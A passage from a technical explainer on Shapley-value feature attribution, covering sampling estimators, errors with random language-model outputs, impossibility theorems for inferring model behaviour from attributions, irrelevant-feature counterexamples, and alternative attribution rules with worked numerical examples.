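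Estimation does not preserve consistency, even if both models use the same sets. With three features and v(S) = |S|, each feature adds 1 in every context. If the attributions are fit to only the sets {1} and {2}, features 1 and 2 each receive 1. Feature 3 is in neither set, so it receives the rest of the total of 3, which is also 1.

If v({1}) now rises from 1 to 1.5 and v({1,3}) from 2 to 2.5, feature 3 still adds exactly 1 in every context, including after feature 1, where it adds 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. But the fit now attributes 1.5 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, which leaves only 0.5 for feature 3.

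Many implementations sample each set together with its complement, the set of the other features. In this example, adding {2,3} and {1,3} gives (1.25, 0.75, 1), the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that such pairs give exact values if interactions involve at most two features and the sample contains enough different sets.

Larger interactions can still cause violations. Suppose a model has four features and outputs 1 when the first three are all present, whether or not the fourth is. If we fit the attributions to {1}, {2}, {3} and their complements, the first three features receive 0.5 each. Feature 4 then receives −0.5 to bring the total to 1, although it has no effect. In a model that always outputs 0, feature 4 would have the same marginal contributions but an estimate of 0.

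Mayer and Wüthrich show that the typical error of sampled Kernel SHAP halves when the number of samples quadruples. Exact Shapley values are consistent, so if a model changes in a way that should not lower a feature's attribution, the estimated attribution can fall by at most the sum of the errors in the estimates before and after the change.

### Estimators that learn to explain

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output a model's attributions directly. Training uses the same kind of regression as Kernel SHAP, but over many inputs at once, so it never needs exact Shapley values. On a set of small photographs, the trained network explained 1,000 images in about 2 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took 7.6 hours. Training the network took 11.6 hours.

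The network's attributions do not automatically have the correct total. FastSHAP can correct them by dividing the gap equally among the M features:

corrected φᵢ = φᵢ + (1/M) × [ f(x) − φ₀ − Σ φⱼ ]

Suppose the exact attributions are (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and the network outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0). The outputs sum to 0.2 less than the exact attributions, so the correction adds 0.05 to each feature, giving (0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.05). The sum of squared errors falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases it. But the last two features have no effect, and the correction changes their attributions from the correct value of zero to 0.05.

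Like rescaling, the correction does not provide consistency, because the gap depends on the network's errors for all the features. Each model also needs its own explanation network, with its own training errors.

The correction helps most when the network trains with it. On census data, the average distance between the estimated and exact attributions was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. They didn't use it in their image experiments, so those attributions aren't guaranteed to be locally accurate.

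### How large are the errors?

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models, for which they could compute exact Shapley values. The table gives the root mean squared error for five of the models, with roughly 100 values of v per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of Kernel SHAP that samples sets differently. OddSHAP is Fumagalli and colleagues' own method.

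| Model | Features | Values of v | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 14 | 1,440 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 1,705 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Errors can't be compared directly across rows because the models' outputs have different scales. Within each row, the two regression methods are more accurate than permutation sampling, but only permutation sampling with fixed orders guarantees consistency. For a single explanation, the smaller error matters more than the guarantee. Someone checking how an attribution changes between two versions of a model may prefer the guarantee, or can use enough samples to make the errors much smaller than the change.

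OddSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and the value of the complement of S, which is also why sampling sets with their complements helps. It first fits a tree model to the sampled values to find important interactions, then fits a regression that includes them and has the correct total. The version that Fumagalli and colleagues tested skips the regression when there are fewer than ten values of v per feature, and returns the Shapley values of the tree model instead. These values add up to the change in the tree model's output, which may differ from the change in the original model's output.

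### When the model's output is random

All these methods treat v(S) as a fixed number, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley axioms still hold in this case. In the paper's experiment, a prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely disease. The researchers remove symptoms, rerun the model, and score each new answer by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt. Local accuracy therefore applies to this similarity score, not to the medical content of the answer.

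Estimated attributions can add up to the wrong total if the software doesn't reuse its scores. With two features, half of v({1}) is added to feature 1's attribution and half is subtracted from feature 2's, so the halves cancel if both attributions use the same estimate. If the software runs the model separately for each feature and estimates v({1}) as 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, the total is off by 0.1.

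Naudot and colleagues show that storing one score for each set restores local accuracy. The attributions then add up to the stored score for the full prompt minus the one for the prompt with no symptoms. Storing scores also reduces the number of answers needed for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the attributions explain one particular collection of random answers, and users may think the model is less random than it is.

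Another option is to explain the expected score, the average over all the answers the model might give. Averaging several answers for each set estimates this score better, but Naudot and colleagues point out that the total will still be wrong if the software draws new answers each time a set appears. Storing the averages would solve this, because each set would then have only one value.

Naudot and colleagues find that symmetry and the null-player property hold with or without storage, but only if the sampled scores meet each property's conditions. Two symptoms that affect the model's answers in the same way will usually get different scores by chance, and therefore different attributions. A symptom with no effect on the probabilities of the answers can also get a non-zero attribution by chance.

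They also tested a method that takes less computation, which computes Shapley values within a small sliding window of neighbouring features and keeps the rest of the prompt. It isn't locally accurate even when the outputs are not random. In their four-feature counterexample, the correct total is 2. They report 1.25, but their definition gives 3.25.

Naudot and colleagues do not discuss consistency. Shapley values of expected scores are consistent, but those of stored scores may not be when we compare two language models. A symptom's expected contributions could rise in every context from one model to the other while its contributions in the stored answers fall by chance. *Shapley in Context* (2026) reports that Baseline Shapley lets users compare a feature's importance across language models. When answers are drawn randomly, this comparison needs enough draws to distinguish a real change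 from chance.

We can avoid the randomness by choosing an answer first and measuring how likely the model is to give it for each set of features. Pollard and Wray do something similar for multiple-choice questions about videos, using the model's internal scores for the answer letters. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) draws 16 answers to each prompt once, then scores the same answers for all 512 combinations of nine data sources. It divides credit among data sources instead of input features, but the technique works for both. Each v(S) is then a fixed number, so exact Shapley values have both properties. The attributions explain why the chosen answer was likely, but not what the model would have said with part of the prompt missing.

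## What can a reader infer from attributions that have both properties?

A reader can infer from exact Shapley values how far the output is from the baseline output and how much each feature contributes on average. In general, the reader can't infer what the model would do if a feature changed, and a feature with an attribution of zero can still determine the output.

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so a reader can always infer that a feature with an attribution of 5 adds at least 5 in some context and at most 5 in some context. Consistency also implies that if a feature's attribution is lower in a new version of the model, its marginal contribution must have fallen in at least one context. The attributions alone don't identify these contexts.

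### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In one, 30 people saw a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms, for which the Shapley values are 1 each. In the other study, 52 people divided the $5 prize in the story about three men and a quiz, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common answer in each study agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

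In the study with the fever and cough tree, people most often split the 60 points equally. Lundberg and colleagues did not choose participants for their knowledge of machine learning. They also did not restrict the numbers participants could enter, so the form did not force an equal split.

These studies are fair evidence that Shapley values match how people share credit in very small models. But all the participants had to divide a total, so something like local accuracy was built into the task. They could also see the whole model, which had only two or three inputs. Nobody had to use an attribution to predict what a model would do, though that is closer to how people use explanations of large models.

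A positive attribution does not mean that the score would fall if the feature were removed. In the sickness example, each symptom has an attribution of +1, but the score would rise from 2 to 5 if the patient's cough went away. A LIME-style fit that gives each missing symptom a weight of ¼ has a slope of −1.4 for each symptom. These slopes are a strange way to divide a score of 2, but they have the right sign for predicting the effect of losing the cough. An attribution can also differ in size from the effect of removal. The first man receives $3 of the quiz prize, but the prize would fall by only $1 without him.

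### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a reader can use attributions to tell how changing the input would affect a model's output. One such use is recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better decision. Another is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis.

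Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** here, another name for local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Together, these properties fix the attributions for any such sum:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[ fⱼ(Xⱼ) ]

Here E is the average over the baseline. Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values both meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't require consistency, but adding that requirement doesn't avoid its conclusion. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the interventional formula gives each feature the same marginal contribution in every context. Any locally accurate and consistent rule that gives zero to features with no effect must then return that contribution. Conditional Shapley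 values can fail linearity when features are dependent, because they can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

The theorem also requires two things of the baseline and the model:

- The question concerns a neighbourhood of x, and some of the baseline must lie outside it.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include any model that has the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and is made of two linear pieces outside it.

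Large enough neural networks with max(0, ·) units meet the second condition. Linear models do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis could be that the output rises with a feature near x, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that fit the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models that fit the alternative. The theorem is

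specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

A test that sees only a feature's attribution can't guarantee better than a 1/2 chance of telling whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature near the explained value. Two models with one feature are enough to show this. Let the explained value be 1 and the baseline 0. Between 0.9 and 1.1, one model outputs x, which rises, and the other outputs 2 − x, which falls. Both output 1 at x = 1. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line from its output at 0.9 to the same output c at 0. Local accuracy gives both models an attribution of 1 − c, which we can make any number by choosing c. If a test answers "falling" with probability q when it sees this attribution, and "rising" otherwise, it is right with probability q for the falling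 model and 1 − q for the rising one. At least one of these probabilities is no more than 1/2.

The one-feature model 7x − 6x² already showed that a positive attribution can go with a falling output. The theorem shows that no other way of reading the number, such as a threshold or a formula that uses x and the baseline, can guarantee better results across a rich class of models. It also goes further than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

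### What the theorem leaves open

Shapley values have both local accuracy and consistency for every model in the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that the two properties conflict. The attribution of 1 − c is exactly the difference between the output and the baseline output. The theorem rules out a guarantee about nearby inputs that relies only on the attributions at x. It still allows inferences that are usually right for trained models, or that use other knowledge about the model. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the exact slope.

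A reader who also has attributions at a second input can work out how much the model's output differs between the two inputs. With a fixed baseline, the totals of two locally accurate explanations differ by exactly that amount. But anyone who can compute the second explanation can get the difference directly by running the model on the second input.

The model's slope at x doesn't depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, a reader can always tell from the slope whether the output is sensitive to a feature (specificity and sensitivity are both 1). The theorem still limits locally accurate and linear methods on the same task.

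They also give an average-case result, in case the theorem depends on rare models. It uses models of the form axⁿ − x, explained at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. This needs a further condition, such as a baseline with an average of zero. For n = 2, a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8 gives 31%, but a single baseline of 0.8 gives only about 2%. The single baseline is close to the explained input, so the attribution depends mostly on how the model behaves near that input.

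### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested these inferences on five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test inputs per network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down, and ran the network on 20 such variants. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases.

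SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The recourse test is unfair to the locally accurate methods, however. It predicts a rising output when the attribution is above some threshold, regardless of whether the feature is above or below its baseline value. Take the linear model 2x with a baseline of 0. At x = −1 the attribution is −2, so a test with a threshold of zero predicts a falling output, although the slope is 2. If a feature is below its baseline as often as above it, the test does no better than chance with these methods, even for a linear model, while gradients don't have this problem.

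In the experiments, Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was zero, the average of the rescaled tabular data, than when it was each feature's lowest possible value. This does not affect the theorem, because it allows the test to take account of x and the baseline. But the results show that the sign of an attribution is an unreliable guide to which way to change a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that uses attributions in a similar way.

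They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, but questions about a single feature need few runs. In the tabular experiments, 20 runs per feature gave the right answer, while each SHAP explanation used about 500 sets of features and 100 background cases.

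Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's overall survival measure. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because each rule is either applied or not, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. The conclusion can still be wrong, because a rule's positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

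### When an irrelevant feature gets the most credit

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva found classifiers in which some features that play no part in securing a decision have larger Shapley values than features that do. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends these examples to many more models.

Relevance can be defined logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained instance guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the output, because whenever a set of changes that includes it changes the output,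 a smaller set without it does too.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that for any set of four or more yes-or-no features, there is a classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. For example, take a classifier with four features that outputs 0 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0, and outputs 1 otherwise. We explain the output of 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1), with all 16 inputs equally likely.

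Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees an output of 1. Setting any of them to 0 can change the output, even with feature 4 fixed. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant. The marginal contributions of feature 4 depend on how many of the other features are known.

| Other features known | v without feature 4 | v with feature 4 | Contribution of feature 4 |
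|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 |
| One | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value weights each row equally, so feature 4 receives −11/64, or about −0.17. The total to divide is 1 − 13/16 = 3/16, so by symmetry the other three features receive 23/192 each, or about 0.12. Feature 4 is irrelevant but has the largest attribution in absolute value, even though the attributions satisfy both local accuracy and consistency.

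A starker case has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and a numerical output. If x₁ = 1, the model outputs 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. We explain the output at (1, 1), again with all inputs equally likely.

| Features known | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 0.25 on its own and subtracts 0.25 when added after feature 2, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 on its own and nothing after feature 1, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Yet when x₁ = 1, the output is the same whatever the value of x₂. Baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) also wrongly ranks feature 2 above feature 1, with values of 1 and 0.5 respectively.

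These results don't depend on sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé and colleagues construct a regression model with two continuous features and an output that changes at a limited rate. Its Shapley values are again zero for the relevant feature and nonzero for the irrelevant one. They then argue that the model can be smoothed to have any required number of derivatives. These are existence results, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

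### Keeping the formula and changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace these results to the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. Their value function is 1 if a set S of features is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. For a numerical output, S is sufficient if fixing its features keeps the output within a chosen tolerance of the value being explained, whatever values the other features take. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

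In the classifier above, features 1, 2 and 3 now receive 1/3 each and feature 4 receives 0. In the two-feature model, with a tolerance of 0.4, feature 1 receives 1 and feature 2 receives 0.

The scores add up to 1 if the output can change by more than the tolerance, so local accuracy holds for the new value function, but the scores no longer divide the model's output among the features. For the model 10x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with the same tolerance, both features must be fixed to keep the output within the tolerance, so each receives ½, even though feature 1 changes the output ten times as much. A lender could not use these scores to divide a 20-point difference in risk. The scores also can't be negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

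Consistency at the level of the model also fails. In the model 0.3x₁ + x₂, fixing feature 2 is enough to keep the output within 0.4 of its value at (1, 1), so feature 2 receives the full score of 1. If the model changes to x₁ + x₂, both features must be fixed, so feature 2's score falls to ½ even though its effect on the output is the same.

Létoffé and colleagues also prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly. They therefore propose sSHAP, a version that requires less computation, in which v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same, or within the tolerance, when the features in S are fixed. To compute sSHAP scores, they replace the model with one that outputs 1 when the original output is preserved and 0 otherwise, then run the ordinary SHAP software.

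SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs across six decision trees from the earlier counterexamples, while sSHAP did so for none. But sSHAP doesn't guarantee this in general. If a yes-or-no classifier outputs 1 at the explained input, the replacement model is the same as the original, so sSHAP still gives the irrelevant feature in the four-feature example a score of −11/64.

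The latest form of the proposal is nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva (2026) describes in a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Part of the method is to check sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which can be the training data or any inputs on which the analyst has run the model. This needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of minimal sets of changes can't exceed the size of the sample.

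His example has seven sampled inputs, including the one being explained, (1, 1, 1, 1). The output is 1 at that input and 0 at (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The smallest sets of features that can be changed to reach one of these four inputs are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so the smallest sufficient sets are {1} and {2, 4}. With the sufficiency-based value function, feature 1 receives 2/3, features 2 and 4 receive 1/6 each, and feature 3 receives 0.

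These scores describe the sample, and the model may behave differently on other inputs. If the analyst next ran the model on (1, 1, 0, 1) and it output 0, feature 3 would become part of every sufficient set. A score of zero therefore means that no sampled input has shown the feature to be relevant.

### Is relevance the right standard?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to measure relevance. Shapley values compare an output with the baseline output, while relevance concerns which feature values guarantee the output. In the four-feature classifier, learning that x₄ = 1 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 5/8. The negative attribution for x₄ correctly reflects this drop, even though x₄ does nothing to guarantee the output of 1.

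Marques-Silva gives an OR model with four features, explained at (0, 0, 0, 1), where feature 4 alone guarantees the output of 1. He calls the other three features "absolutely unimportant". If all inputs are equally likely, each of those three has a Shapley value of about −0.06, and feature 4 has one of about 0.23. Knowing that a feature is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when the other features are unknown, so the small negative values are reasonable as measures of average effect.

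A feature also counts as relevant whether it changes the output almost every time or only rarely. One input with a different output can be enough, however rare or unrealistic that input is. In the four-feature classifier, feature 1 would still be relevant if (0, 1, 1, 1) were the only input with an output of 0.

This reply defends the definition of Shapley values but not the way many people interpret them. Létoffé and colleagues cite an early paper on Shapley explanations for the view that a value of zero means a feature contributes nothing to the prediction. The two-feature model is a counterexample, because its relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. Users should ask for a sufficient set to learn which facts are enough to secure a decision, and for Shapley values to learn why a risk estimate is 20 points above average.

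### Measuring what the sum leaves out

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make a broader objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that people often want an explanation to help them decide what to do or understand why one outcome occurred instead of another, and that dividing an output among features doesn't necessarily help with either. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the paper also contains simple models whose SHAP values disagree with human intuition, which limits how far we can generalise from Lundberg and Lee's user studies.

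The models x₁x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ have the same Shapley values, 0.5 for each feature, when explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). However, setting feature 1 to zero reduces the output by 1 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second, so a reader cannot infer the size of this reduction from the attributions alone.

*Shapley Residuals* (2021), a follow-up paper by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, measures how much information is lost in this way. For each feature, the method considers every step in which any feature joins a set. It assigns the step the chosen feature's marginal contribution if that feature joins, and zero if another does. It then finds the function on sets whose changes across these steps match the assigned values with the least squared error. The function's total change from the empty set to the full set is the chosen feature's Shapley value, and the remaining errors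 are its Shapley residual.

For feature 1 in the model x₁x₂, the calculation is as follows.

| Step | Recorded change | Best fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 joins the empty set | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Feature 1 joins feature 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 joins the empty set | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 joins feature 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The best fit rises by a total of ½, the Shapley value, whichever feature joins first. The size of the residual (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is also ½. In the model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, feature 1 contributes the same amount in both contexts, so an exact fit exists and the residual is zero.

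With two features, each residual is half the absolute value of the interaction, s. In the two-feature counterexample, s is −0.5, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 but a residual of 0.25. A feature that never affects v has a residual of zero. A reader can therefore use the residual to spot an attribution of zero that comes from contributions that cancel out.

The residual can't reveal every problem, because it depends only on v. For example, the rising and falling models in the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem have a single feature, and with one feature the residual is always zero.

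## What follows from weakening one property or adding a third?

Without local accuracy, many symmetric rules are consistent, and some of them rank features better than the Shapley value does. Weakening consistency modestly adds only mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split, which give credit to features the model never uses. Adding a requirement often makes it impossible to satisfy all of them together. With four or more features, for example, no consistent rule gives every group of features at least what the group produces alone in every case where some division of the total would.

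### Weighting contexts by their size

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) gives a three-feature game that shows why someone might give up local accuracy. Feature 1 is worth nothing alone but raises any group it joins to the maximum of 10. Features 2 and 3 are worth 7 each alone and 7 together. The table shows each feature's marginal contribution, averaged over groups of the same size that it joins.

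| Features already known | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| One | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley value is the plain average of the three rows above it. Keeping the two features with the highest Shapley values gives the pair {2, 3}, which is worth 7, while either pair that includes feature 1 is worth 10.

With row weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the attributions become 2.5, 2 and 2. Feature 1 now ranks first, but the attributions add up to 6.5 instead of 10. Like the Banzhaf value, any rule with fixed, non-negative weights is symmetric and consistent, but only equal weights make the total correct for every model.

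WeightedSHAP, which Yongchan Kwon and James Zou proposed in 2022, uses this freedom. It computes attributions under several weightings, some favouring small contexts and others large ones, and keeps the weighting that scores best on a measure the user chooses. One such measure is how quickly the model's output approaches f(x) as features are added in order of importance.

Choosing the weights separately for each model or prediction can break consistency, as can drawing new feature orders for each model. A user who wants to compare models has to fix the weights in advance.

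Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence, in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, of what is gained by giving up local accuracy. They explained small tree ensembles trained on 12 datasets, using 100 predictions from each. To score a ranking, they added the features from the highest attribution to the lowest and summed v over the steps, so a ranking scores well if its top features raise the output quickly. On eight datasets, the Banzhaf value scored 0.3% to 28% higher than the best of ten weightings like those in WeightedSHAP. Those ten include the Shapley value, so the Banzhaf value must have scored higher than it too on all eight. The score depends only on the order of the features, so it doesn't measure whether the sizes of the attributions are useful.

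### Choosing features instead of dividing credit

Fryer and colleagues argue that the Shapley axioms can work against feature selection, where the aim is to find a small set of features that performs well. Local accuracy requires the attributions to sum to the value of the full set, even if a smaller set is just as good or better. They illustrate this with a taxi that passes the homes of passengers 1 and 2 on the way to passenger 3's. Riding alone, the passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays the highest fare among its members. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, although passengers 1 and 2 add nothing to the fare once passenger 3 is in the car.

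Removing one feature at a time gives (0, 0, 3) for the taxi and (3, 0, 0) for the game in the table, so it identifies the most useful feature in both. But when two features are identical, it gives both zero, and dropping every feature with a zero would lose the information they share. Changing the weights therefore doesn't solve the selection problem in general.

Symmetry causes problems when features overlap. In a simulation by Fryer and colleagues, the outcome was the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature was the same sum plus different noise. The fourth feature adds no information about the outcome once the other three are known. With v defined as the share of variance that a linear model explains, its Shapley value was still 0.26, compared with 0.16 for each of the others. Average absolute SHAP values for a tree model gave the same ranking, so picking the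 top three features would include the redundant one. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for the reduction in a model's prediction error, ranked it last.

SAGE uses the same axioms, so the difference must come from the value function. SAGE also failed on a simulated version of the game in the table. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms don't guarantee good feature selection, and that each value function needs its own justification. They also point out that anyone who has computed exact Shapley values already knows the value of every subset and can pick the best one.

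### Giving up linearity

Li and colleagues blame linearity for some of the Shapley value's poor rankings. They give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gets the best possible score. When they add the games together, each player's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the two games, but the resulting ranking gets the worst possible score. They found this example almost instantly by random search.

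Local accuracy, consistency and symmetry together imply linearity, so a symmetric method that isn't linear must lack local accuracy or consistency. Li and colleagues propose methods that fit an additive model to v over all sets of features by minimising the sum of the errors raised to some power p. With p = 2, the slopes are the Banzhaf values. Larger powers put more emphasis on the worst errors and make the method nonlinear when there are more than two features. With p = 5, the ranking scored higher than both the Banzhaf value and the best of the ten weightings on eight of the 12 datasets.

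These methods give up local accuracy, and at least one of them is not consistent either. Take the version that minimises the largest error. For the model z₁z₂z₃, it gives each feature 1/3. For z₁z₂z₃ + 10z₂z₃, it gives feature 1 nothing, although feature 1 has the same marginal contribution in every context of both models. (Li and colleagues do list an axiom called consistency, but it means something else: a feature that always adds the same amount must receive that amount, and adding such a feature must not affect the others.)

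In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) instead keep only linearity, because they consider local accuracy and the null-player property too restrictive. In their two-feature example, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is fixed at its value in the input being explained and the other varies uniformly between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to every output of the model then adds 5 to both attributions, even though no marginal contribution has changed. Linearity alone therefore allows rules, such as this one, that are neither locally accurate nor consistent.

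### Letting attributions follow the total

Weak monotonicity is a milder version of consistency. It requires that a feature's attribution not fall when none of its marginal contributions falls and the total to be divided doesn't fall either. André Casajus and Frank Huettner proved in 2014 that, with three or more features, the rules that combine this condition with local accuracy and symmetry are exactly the mixtures

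φᵢ = α × (Shapley value of i) + (1 − α) × (total / M)

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the Shapley value, and at α = 0 it is an equal split.

With α = ½, the model x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁ from the first worked example gets the attributions 0.65 and 0.55. When the 0.2x₁ term is removed, both become 0.5. Feature 2's attribution falls although its contributions stay the same, which violates consistency. Weak monotonicity allows the fall because the total drops from 1.2 to 1.

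An equal share of the total makes little sense for a feature, though it may be a reasonable minimum income for a player in a game. If a model has ten features, the difference to explain is 20 points and α is 0.9, a feature the model never uses still receives 0.2 points. If we also require unused features to receive zero, α must be 1, and only the Shapley value remains.

### Faster rules with a correct total

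Other economists have proposed rules that give up consistency for speed. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, use only the smallest and largest sets of features. Their preferred rule, called ESENSC_rev2, works as follows:

1. For each feature, average what it adds on its own to the baseline and what the output loses when that feature alone is missing.
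2. Add up these averages and subtract the sum from the total to be divided.
3. Divide the remainder, positive or negative, equally among the features, leaving out any feature for which both numbers in step 1 are zero.

With M features, this takes only 2M + 2 values of v, or 62 for 30 features. The rule is locally accurate, and step 3 gives unused features zero. With two or three features, the result equals the Shapley value if step 3 leaves no feature out. With four or more, the rule does not use sets of intermediate size.

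Step 3 also makes the rule inconsistent. In the four-feature model z₁, feature 1 receives 1. In 1.1z₁ + z₂z₃z₄, the averages from step 1 are 1.1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for each of the others. They add up to 2.6, but the total is 2.1, so step 3 subtracts 0.125 from each and feature 1 ends up with 0.975. Its attribution has fallen even though its effect has risen by 10%. The total has more than doubled, so the rule also violates weak monotonicity.

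For some models, the rule gives no answer. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of its four features are present, no feature adds anything alone, and removing any one from the full set changes nothing. Step 3 therefore leaves out every feature, and the total of 1 is not assigned to any of them. Hiraki and colleagues prove that no other rule using only these sets can fix this while keeping local accuracy and zero credit for unused features. The sets don't show which features matter in sets of intermediate size, so any one feature might be unused. Hiraki and colleagues argue that such cases almost never arise with real data.

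They also tested proportional attribution, which divides the total in proportion to what each feature adds on its own. This works badly when some contributions are negative. If feature 1 alone gives −3, feature 2 alone gives 2 and both together give 1, the attributions are 3 and −2. The Shapley values are −2 and 3, so the proportional rule gets both signs wrong. Hiraki and colleagues designed a version that prevents such reversals, but it can still produce extreme attributions. If the features give 10 and −9 alone and 15 together, it attributes 150 and −135 to them, while the Shapley values are 17 and −2.

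In experiments on California house prices, ESENSC_rev2 approximated exact Shapley values about as well as permutation sampling, for both a neural network and a tree ensemble, and took much less time. The proportional rules were often far off. But the test used only one dataset, with eight real features and eight of random noise. Noise features have little effect on the model, so the results don't show how well ESENSC_rev2 works when many features interact.

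### Giving each group what it produces

Game theorists often want an allocation under which no group of players could do better by leaving. If we measure v from the baseline output, the core is the set of attributions that add up to v(N) and give every group S a total of at least v(S).

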